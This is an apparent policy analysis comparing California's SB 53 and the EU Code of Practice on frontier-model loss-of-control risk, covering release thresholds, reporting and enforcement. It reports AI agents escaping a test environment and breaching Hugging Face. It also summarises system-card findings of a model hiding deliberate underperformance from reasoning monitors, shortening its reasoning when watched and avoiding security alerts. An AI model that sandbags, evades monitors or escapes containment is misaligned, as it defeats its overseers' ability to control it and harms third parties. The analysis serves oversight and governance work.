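| When must a developer hold a model back? | When it hasn't determined that the risks are acceptable | Only when its own framework requires it | When the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
| Who sets the standard? | The signatory, which must justify it | The large developer | The law, as a court interprets it |
| Does a regulator approve the release? | No | No | No |
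| Must the developer be able to shut the model down? | No separate duty, but shutdown is part of the definition of loss of control | No | Yes, for copies it controls |

The ban would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was evaluating its models, although lawyers could have argued over whether the evaluation was "reasonable". Senator Wiener's claim that SB 1047 would have covered the incident is more convincing when applied to the bill's reporting duty, which would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. These included incidents in which a model acted autonomously without a user's request.

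### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and he wanted rules based on empirical evidence of how AI systems were developing. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

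The objection about computing power applies equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The objection about settings is reasonable for a model that advises on loans or medical treatment, but weak for loss of control. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, which hardly looks like a high-risk setting, and attacked another company.

His demand for evidence was stronger, and it shaped SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener rewrote the bill around the expert group's principle of "trust, but verify". But evidence may arrive too late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that if capabilities suddenly jumped, waiting could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk.

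Besides evidence, political pressure also influenced the legislation. Pho reported that eight of California's members of Congress had intervened over SB 1047, and Winshell (2025) wrote in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

By late 2026 there was much more evidence of risks that had been hypothetical when SB 53 passed. Ziosi and colleagues describe them as serious, documented concerns. Newsom's executive order that September revived parts of a bill he had vetoed, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026).

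In November the state's expert advisers recommended a power to cap the use of AI to design its successors, in addition to the emergency shutdown power. The Governor of California does not list a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk among the main proposals, although the proposed state standards could include one.

### An illustration: recall and the tolerable risk

The following calculation illustrates how much a release decision can depend on whether the developer could undo the release. It appears in neither the Code nor SB 53.

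Let p be the probability that a release leads to a disaster, H the harm in dollars, and r the share of that harm that a recall would avert, mainly by ending access to the model. The expected loss is then:

p(1 − r)H

If p is 1 in 1,000 and H is $10 billion, the expected loss is $1 million when a recall averts 90 per cent of the harm (r = 0.9) and $10 million when it averts none (r = 0). A company that will accept an expected loss of up to $1 million can therefore tolerate a probability of 1 in 1,000 in the first case but only 1 in 10,000 in the second.

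| Share averted by recall (r) | Expected loss if p is 1 in 1,000 | Highest p for an expected loss of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.9 | $1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | $5 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0 | $10 million | 1 in 10,000 |

Lowering the estimated probability that a company can recall a model from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the tolerable probability tenfold, as does lowering it from 0.9 to zero. A company that is slightly too confident in its ability to recall a model could therefore accept ten times as much risk as it intends.

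The method is most useful for comparing two ways of releasing the same model. If p and H are the same for both, and r is 0.9 for a hosted release and zero for an open-weight one, the expected loss from the open-weight release is ten times as large, whatever the values of p and H. In practice, publishing the weights might also raise p, because users can remove the safeguards.

The method cannot show whether a release is acceptable at all, because nobody knows p, the probability that the release ends in disaster. Tests measure the failure rate per session, not p. If reasonable experts put p anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, the expected loss without a recall is between $100,000 and $100 million. A company could then justify either releasing the model or holding it back by choosing which expert to believe.

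It may also be impossible to express H in money. Economists put a monetary value on lives for some purposes, but no sum could compensate for human extinction or a permanent loss of control over society. If H is infinite, any p above zero gives an infinite expected loss, and the company could never release a model under the formula. If the company leaves such outcomes out of the calculation, it ignores the worst possible harms.

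A single value of r can also be misleading, because a recall is least likely to work when the model has escaped control. Suppose there are ten equally likely disasters. A recall would completely prevent nine of them, which would cost $10 billion each, but would do nothing about the tenth, which would cost $100 billion. The average r is 0.9, but with p at 1 in 1,000 the expected loss is 0.001 × 0.1 × $100 billion, or $10 million, the same as in the original example with no recall.

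### Who should set the acceptable level?

The main argument for leaving the decision to developers is that they know their models best. A company's own rule can also be clearer than a legal ban. Under SB 1047, a developer might have learned what "unreasonable risk" meant only when a court rejected its interpretation.

A regulator might also be too strict, because people would blame it for accidents but seldom give it credit for useful models. Newsom raised a similar concern about limiting innovation in his veto message.

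The best argument against letting developers set their own acceptable risk levels is that other people bear most of the harm. A company worth $2 billion can't lose more than $2 billion, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster gives it an expected loss of at most $2 million, while society's expected loss is $10 million. Even an honest company would take too much risk if it weighed only its own costs and benefits. Competition makes this worse if a company expects a less careful rival to release a similar model anyway.

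Risks that look small to each company can also add up. If ten companies each release ten models a year, and each release has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. Yet every company could truthfully describe its own releases as low-risk. The Code requires a signatory to judge the overall risk from its own model, but no company is responsible for the combined risk from all companies' releases.

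In November, Newsom accused President Trump of leaving AI regulation to the companies and "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". The criticism also applies to SB 53, which lets large developers write the rules they must follow.

On balance, public authorities should set the limit for disasters that a company could never pay for. But an official limit on p would be almost impossible to enforce, because regulators can't measure p any better than companies can. Regulators can check r more easily, because a developer can demonstrate how quickly it can shut down a hosted model. California's experts recommended requiring this demonstration from developers of large systems. Regulators could also require a period of hosted use before a developer publishes the weights. Once the weights are published, r is close to zero whatever the developer has demonstrated, so the decision to publish them depends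 almost entirely on an estimate of p that nobody can check.

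## Reports due before or at release

A company that decides to release a model must also report how it assessed the risks. SB 53 requires it to publish a transparency report. The Code requires a framework and a Model Report, which the AI Office receives in full and the public sees only in part.

| Document | Who writes it | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer; large ones add summaries of risk assessments | The public | By release |
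| Framework under the Code | Signatories | The AI Office in full; the public in summary, where necessary | Confirmed at least two weeks before release; with the Office within five business days of that |
| Model Report | Signatories | The AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later |
| Summary of the Model Report | Signatories, where necessary | The public | No deadline |

### California's transparency report

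A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the basic report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items is about risk, so a developer below the revenue threshold can comply without mentioning loss of control.

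A large developer must add summaries of:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its framework
- the results
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took under its framework for this model

The statute sets no minimum length for these summaries. The developer decides when a modification is substantial, although it must explain in its framework how it decides. A good framework would count a large gain in the model's ability to work unattended as substantial, even if it took little extra training.

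The developer may put all of this in a longer document, such as a system card. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If it redacts anything, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, but doesn't have to send it to anyone.

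The redaction rule probably has little effect on risk assessments, because the law requires only summaries of them. A company can leave a troubling detail out of a summary without marking a redaction. The main protection against this is the ban on materially false or misleading statements.

### The Code's framework and Model Report

Under the Code, a framework is confirmed once it has all the approvals that the company's own rules require. The company must confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets access to the unredacted text within five business days of confirmation, so it may have the framework for only a week before release.

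The Model Report applies the framework to a particular model. As Samwald and colleagues set out, it must include:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision
- all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
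- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's full abilities drawn out
- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or the reason there were none
- changes that affect how companies manage these risks, such as reasoning that people find harder to read

The conditions under which the justification fails are especially useful for loss of control, because the company can watch for them after release. In the earlier monitoring example, a million sessions include 1,000 attempts to weaken the monitoring, and human reviewers miss a tenth of those that get past the automated monitor. If the monitor misses a share m of attempts, the number that succeed is 1,000 × m × 0.1, or 100m. A company that accepts at most 50 successful attempts per million sessions could write that its justification fails once the monitor misses more than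 half of all attempts. Engineers can check that condition every week, which they couldn't do with a promise to reconsider if "our understanding of the risk changes".

Five random samples show the AI Office what a test looks like, but they will rarely reveal uncommon behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of runs, five samples have about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.98⁵), and 150 samples have about a 95 per cent chance. The Office can ask for a larger set, and the company must also supply any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk.

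A company may redact the Model Report only if national security law requires it. The company can refer to information it has already given the Office, and small and medium-sized companies may provide less detail.

A signatory can file the full report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification, the conditions under which that justification would fail, the account of the decision and any changes, such as less readable reasoning. The test results, the samples and the limits of the safeguards can be left until the full report. The Code doesn't explain how the Office judges good faith, or whether it has to do so before release.

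### What the public sees

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A Model Report summary must describe the risk assessment results and safeguards at a high level. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish the conditions under which their justification fails, or any samples. They also need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer than an earlier one.

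Customers who let an agent work unattended can prevent harm from loss of control, but they need to know which failures the developer's monitoring tends to miss. A signatory could therefore make only a weak case that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office already has the full report.

California's duty is stricter, because a large developer must publish its summaries by release whether or not it thinks they are necessary. The report must be on the company's website, so Europeans can read it too. For a model below California's computing threshold, however, the public has only Measure 10.2 to rely on.

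### A calendar for a release on 1 October

The invented company in the earlier examples releases its hosted model in California and the EU on Thursday 1 October 2026. The calendar below allows 20 business days for finding outside evaluators and another 20 for testing, as in the Code's example. It adds ten business days, the company's own allowance, for the release decision and the writing. It does not account for public holidays.

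| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 July 2026 | Open the public call for outside evaluators |
| 20 August | Start the full evaluations |
| 16 September | Finish the evaluations |
| 17 September | Last day to confirm the framework under the two-week rule |
| 17 to 30 September | Decide whether the risks are acceptable; write both reports |
| 24 September | Last day to give the AI Office a framework confirmed on 17 September |
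| 1 October | Release; publish the transparency report; file the Model Report or the interim version |
| 22 October | Last day for the full Model Report, if the Office accepts the delay |
| 1 April 2027 | Updated Model Report, if the model is still among the company's most capable |

This company already had to confirm its framework in April. The September date matters for a company that notifies the Commission after 20 August, for instance because it decides late to train a model further, which takes it over the threshold. The Code doesn't specify whether the two-week rule covers updates to an existing framework, so a cautious company would confirm those by 17 September as well.

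Two weeks is short enough that a new signatory could see its test results and then set its risk tiers just above them. In this calendar, the tests end the day before the last date for confirming the framework. The AI Office should compare the date of confirmation with the dates of the tests.

The company doesn't need to make the April update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. It must update the report earlier if something materially undermines its justification, such as a near miss or a new way of using the model. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. It has five business days from confirming the update to send it to the Office, so customers may start using the new version before the Office receives the report.

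### When a regulator first reads the assessment

Under both sets of rules, officials may not see the full assessment until release day or later. The AI Office has known since March that the model is coming, and it has the company's framework, but the framework contains the company's rules, not its test results. In California, the company doesn't have to file the transparency report with any agency. Officials can read it on the company's website, although the Office of Emergency Services may already have a summary of the risks from internal use.

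If the company uses the extra 15 business days, the AI Office receives the company's conclusions on 1 October and most of the evidence on 22 October. If the evidence turned out to be poor, the Office could still seek to end access to a hosted model. But if the company had published the weights, people would by then have been downloading them for three weeks.

The reasons for late filing don't justify sending the evidence after the conclusions, because a company needs its test results before it can determine that the risk is acceptable. By release day, only the writing should remain unfinished. Companies do often change a model in its last weeks of development, so an early report might describe a version that nobody will use. An office that received every report in advance might also appear to have approved releases it hadn't had time to study. The next revision of the Code could at least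 restrict the extension to hosted models. Until then, nothing in the Code stops signatories from filing early, and those that plan to publish their weights should.

### GPT-6 Astra's system card

Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI outlined in July how its safety work aligns with the Code. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model, so it met California's deadline. The table compares the card with what the two instruments require on loss of control. The Model Report goes to the AI Office, so a gap in the public card doesn't prove a breach of the Code.

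| Required item | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Reasons the risk is acceptable (Code) | Astra respects security limits better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol; OpenAI also monitors all use of tools |
| Conditions under which the reasons fail (Code) | OpenAI won't accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" |
| Outside evaluators (both) | AISI ran four tests related to monitoring, in limited time |
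| Limits of the safeguards (Code) | Monitors probably can't reliably catch deliberate underperformance |
| Less readable reasoning (Code) | A decline, with detailed results |

The card reports weaknesses in monitoring. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the cases, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In a separate test of sabotage, a sensitive monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught almost every attempt. OpenAI's everyday monitoring did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that pages the security team.

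Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to misbehave, so they measure ability more than tendency. One worrying exception came from a test in which OpenAI had told Astra to attack a decoy system. Just telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning made it write less, and that monitor then missed some attacks. A monitor with full access still caught them all.

AISI's contribution also shows why the extent of outside involvement matters, since a summary that mentioned only "testing by AISI" would have suggested much more assurance than the work provided. AISI found that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve only those that would take a person under four minutes. A model that can do more without writing anything down leaves less for a monitor to read. But AISI couldn't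 complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and it made no claim about how well people can monitor the model overall.

The weakest item is the condition under which OpenAI's reasons would fail, because the promise doesn't state the limit as a number. OpenAI relies mainly on the model's alignment and adds monitoring as a further layer, but it acknowledges that the alignment tests can prove less because Astra is aware of being tested. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring a model's reasoning "has no good substitute now", The Stack reported. If OpenAI published a figure, such as the lowest detection rate it would accept in the sabotage test, outsiders could judge whether the next model has crossed the limit.

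Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, uses the same decision to criticise the Code. She argues that releasing Astra despite the decline was a value judgement, and that the Code lets companies decide which judgements are relevant enough to disclose. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where such judgements arise, so that every company has to record its choices at the same points. This would make reports easier to compare, though a company could still answer vaguely at every point.

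OpenAI has revised the card several times. On 9 September, six days after release, it expanded the section on the limitations of its alignment tests and clarified that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. On 29 September it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. In California, a new product like this requires a new transparency report only if the company has substantially modified the model. Under the Code, a material change in how people use a model can be grounds for updating the Model Report. The Code's rule is better suited to loss of control, because an always-on agent has more opportunities to escape supervision than a chatbot with the same weights.

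### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic's system cards give an explicit rating for alignment risk, which makes them easier to compare over time. However, the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 initially contained two different ratings. On 25 June, 16 days after release, Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. The mistake overstated the risk, so it probably did little harm, but understating the risk would have been more serious because many people read only the summary.

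In the card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic refers readers to its August Risk Report to explain why the rating rose to "low". According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that report covers events only up to 15 July. Readers therefore need the report for the reasoning and the card for later evidence. The Code expressly allows such cross-references in a Model Report, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether a company may spread its summaries across several documents. The safest course is to include a short version of the reasoning in the system card.

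## Checking compliance and enforcing the duties

A company can publish every report on time without having run the tests the reports are supposed to be based on. The Attorney General is mainly responsible for catching this in California, while the EU relies on the AI Office, which has much stronger powers.

### Who can act in California

Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty if it:

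- fails to publish or send a document that the law requires
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- breaks its own framework

Penalties under SB 53 depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company released three models without the required risk summaries, a court might count three violations, for a maximum of $3 million, or six if each omission also violated the company's framework, for a maximum of $6 million.

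A company has a defence if it made a false statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. That defence covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework can still be liable for breaking it.

SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers. If a smaller frontier developer neglected its more basic duties, the Attorney General would have to rely on another law, probably California's Unfair Competition Law. That law prohibits unlawful business practices, which lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes. Its civil penalty is normally at most $2,500 per violation, but the total can grow quickly if a court counts each affected customer as a separate violation.

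SB 53 gives nobody an express power to inspect a model, order an audit or halt a release. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports but can't fine anyone. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has general powers to investigate, and at the end of September 2026 he served a subpoena on OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) adds that the state is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with Californian law. Bonta also said his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

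California's Attorney General has one further source of influence over OpenAI, which began as a charity. When the company restructured in October 2025, his office negotiated concessions, including a commitment to prioritise safety, according to the office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). No such agreement covers OpenAI's competitors.

### What the AI Office can do

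Only the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It has four main powers:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents aren't enough to judge compliance or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can ask for access to the source code.
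- Article 93 lets it request that the company comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 101 lets it fine the company.

The Commission can fine a company that refuses a request under Article 93, so the request works much like an order. It can also fine a company for breaching its duties, supplying misleading information or denying access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3 per cent of that turnover.

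The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Act doesn't repeat this condition for a withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate", even though a recall is usually more drastic. The company can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding. If a panel of independent scientists suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can alert the Office.

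| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces the duties? | The Attorney General | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Can they demand documents? | Yes, under general investigative powers | Yes |
| Can they test the model? | No express power in SB 53 | Yes |
| Can they restrict or recall it? | Not under SB 53; a court might order it under another law | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

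The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, except over models that were already on the market a year earlier. By early December it did not appear to have announced a fine, formal evaluation or recall under them, though it may have requested information privately. Four months is a short time for an EU investigation, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence of how willing the Office is to bring one.

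### Employees who report problems

Both regulators rely heavily on documents that the companies write about themselves. Staff may know what those documents leave out.

SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, or retaliate against them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53.

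For loss of control, it will often be easier to rely on a breach of the law than to show a specific danger. Suppose a researcher learns that her company skipped a sabotage test that it promised in its framework. She might struggle to show that this created a specific danger of more than 50 deaths, but she doesn't have to, because breaking the framework is itself a violation.

The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to each person who makes one, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

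Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer on a product team who discovers that somebody has disabled the monitoring may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a breach of the law to the government, but it helps less if the danger breaks no law. SB 53's own protections also don't cover reports to journalists, outside evaluators or, strangely, the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

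In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and sometimes protects people who go public. But EU countries implement it through their national laws, so it may give little protection to an engineer in San Francisco.

### The Midas Project's complaint

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, lists the releases involved: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had not published a risk tier for loss of control, or for the other risks in its framework, for any of these models. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder,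 argued that companies may choose their own rules but must then follow them.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that its separate Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the framework it published in May explained how its practices fit particular regulations. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and put Astra at the highest level for hacking. The Midas Project answered that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control.

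The wording of OpenAI's framework supports only part of the complaint. In it, OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", but doesn't promise to publish a tier for each model. It also describes most of the loss-of-control scheme as exploratory. It has set no tiers for harmful manipulation, so it couldn't have assigned one. Forlini also reports that OpenAI has committed to different safeguards for each tier, but the published framework doesn't list any.

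OpenAI is more open about what it does internally. It says it reviews the tiers for each category of risk when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, and currently estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control. If it didn't do this for Astra, it broke its framework. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, but the Attorney General could demand the records. The AI Office should already have a Model Report on Astra that explains why OpenAI considered the risk acceptable.

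The complaint is most convincing about the missing public assessment, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. OpenAI also says in its framework that its transparency reports document these results.

OpenAI could argue that Astra's system card covers catastrophic risk under other headings, since SB 53 prescribes no format and accepts a system card as a transparency report. In the card, OpenAI reports that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions or circumvent controls in realistic tests, and it describes the weaknesses in its monitoring. But a comparison with an older model doesn't establish how likely either one is to cause a catastrophe, and an assessment of catastrophic risk should address that.

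OpenAI's reliance on its Preparedness Framework is weak because OpenAI named a different document as its framework under SB 53. A court could still accept that the system cards contain enough information. The Midas Project has a reasonable case that the summaries were inadequate, but a much weaker case that every missing tier is a violation. OpenAI could settle most of the argument by adding a paragraph to each system card stating the tier and the reasons for it.

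The Attorney General does not appear to have taken any public action over the missing tiers.

### Earlier complaints

The Midas Project had made a similar allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had reached OpenAI's "high" threshold for cybersecurity risk. The group said this should have triggered safeguards against deception and sabotage. OpenAI rejected that interpretation but conceded that its own wording was "ambiguous". It said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report it released with the model.

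A company that waits until the day it releases a model to clarify a binding rule can choose a meaning that the model satisfies, which makes this a poor way to clarify one. OpenAI may always have intended its interpretation, but the interpretation would have been more persuasive if OpenAI had published it before the test results arrived.

Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a clearer case at xAI. In August 2025 the company wrote that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the release did not breach it, but the same conduct today could lead to a penalty if the framework contained no exception for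 coding models. Model Republic argues that loss of control is, if anything, a greater risk when a model works as an agent.

Model Republic also reports that Google appears to have given users access to an unannounced model for seven days while citing the previous model's evaluation. SB 53 requires a new or substantially modified frontier model to have its own transparency report by release, so whether such a model needed one would depend on how much it had changed.

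xAI's numerical limit made the departure obvious to anybody who could read a test score, whereas the dispute over OpenAI's tiers depends on phrases such as "where appropriate".

### The lawsuits of November 2026

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

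The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give the state detailed information about all of the incidents. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

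California probably sued under laws other than SB 53 because of the remedies they offer. *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its business practices as well as pay penalties. SB 53 provides only for penalties, but it expressly preserves remedies under other laws. The state had also concluded that the breach was not reportable under SB 53, which would have made a case under that law awkward.

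The published safety rules may still matter in court. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and gave the public false assurances, and both are easier to prove when a company has put its promises in writing.

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, also in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings about the technology.

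SB 53 doesn't provide for such a halt, and winning one in court will be hard. The Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs, but not the Attorney General, to show that they have lost money or property. A judge may also hesitate to stop an entire line of research when the Legislature chose a law based on disclosure. Bonta's case is narrower, and a court could grant his request by ordering one company to improve its containment and monitoring.

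Attorneys general in other states also want more information about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

### Proposals to change SB 53

In August, OpenAI asked that SB 53 require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Constantin reports that OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

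The proposed definition closely fits the Hugging Face breach, but it would leave out an agent that sabotages its own developer's monitoring, or one that shuts down a factory without taking any data. For loss of control, a better definition would cover any serious action that the developer had not authorised, whoever owned the computer.

OpenAI's request also met suspicion because the company had lobbied against the law a year earlier. The technology executive Darren Kimura argues in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that large companies can absorb the cost of new rules more easily than their competitors. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't make the proposal bad. California could limit the burden by applying the new duties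 only to large developers, as it does with most of SB 53.

Senator Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the stronger SB 1047. In November, the expert advisers proposed independent testing and an emergency shutdown power. These proposals resemble parts of that bill, so the debate has moved somewhat towards his position.

In Carnegie's November report, Ziosi and colleagues take a more gradual approach. They want California to build up the organisations that can evaluate models and check companies' claims. In their view, how much detail frameworks must include and how incident reports are sorted will shape the law for years. Both matter for loss of control. A more detailed framework might have prevented the argument over OpenAI's tiers, and if California asks for more incident reports, it will need people who can recognise the important ones.

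Those people are scarce. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to California's Office of Emergency Services. The methods are also immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, warns that measures of loss of control and a system of certified assessors do not yet exist and will take years to build. A law that required audits now could therefore produce certificates that mean little. California could begin by auditing procedures, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, and add judgements about risk as the methods improve.

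New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is stricter than SB 53 in two ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither change would do much to address loss of control unless the definition of an incident also covered escapes that hurt nobody.

### Federal pre-emption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

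As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law that overrides SB 53. Barmann noted in mid-November that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress, despite support from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order alone can't repeal a state law. No court appears to have blocked SB 53, so companies must still comply.

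Congress could replace SB 53 with a federal law without weakening its rules. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", which would write state laws including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act appeared in the same week. Companies would then follow one national rule instead of several similar state ones. But if only a federal agency could enforce it, California's Attorney General would lose his power to act when that agency did not. Congress could avoid this by letting states enforce the federal law too.

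Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal standard for incident reports that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then follow the federal standard instead, but breaking it also breaks California law.

### Can a fine deter a harm that nobody can undo?

A penalty deters a company that cares only about money when the expected cost of a violation exceeds the gain. If q is the probability of a penalty, F its size and G the gain, the condition is:

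qF > G

Suppose the invented company, with $2 billion in revenue, could earn an extra $10 million by skipping a month of tests, and would have a 50 per cent chance of paying the maximum penalty for one violation. In California the maximum is $1 million, so the expected cost is $500,000, far too little to deter the company. It would take more than 20 separate violations for the expected cost to exceed the gain. In the EU the maximum fine is $60 million, so the expected cost is $30 million and the company would be better off running the tests.

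The company's revenue is about $5.5 million a day, so California's maximum penalty equals less than five hours of revenue and the EU's equals about 11 days. A regulator would probably seek less than the maximum for a first offence.

The size of SB 53's penalties is a stronger objection to the law than their timing. The Attorney General doesn't have to wait for a disaster to seek a penalty, because a missing report or a skipped test is a violation even if the model turns out to be harmless. A larger penalty for the same violations could therefore deter conduct that makes an irreversible loss of control more likely. But it would work only if someone discovered the violations, and evidence of a skipped test is usually inside the company.

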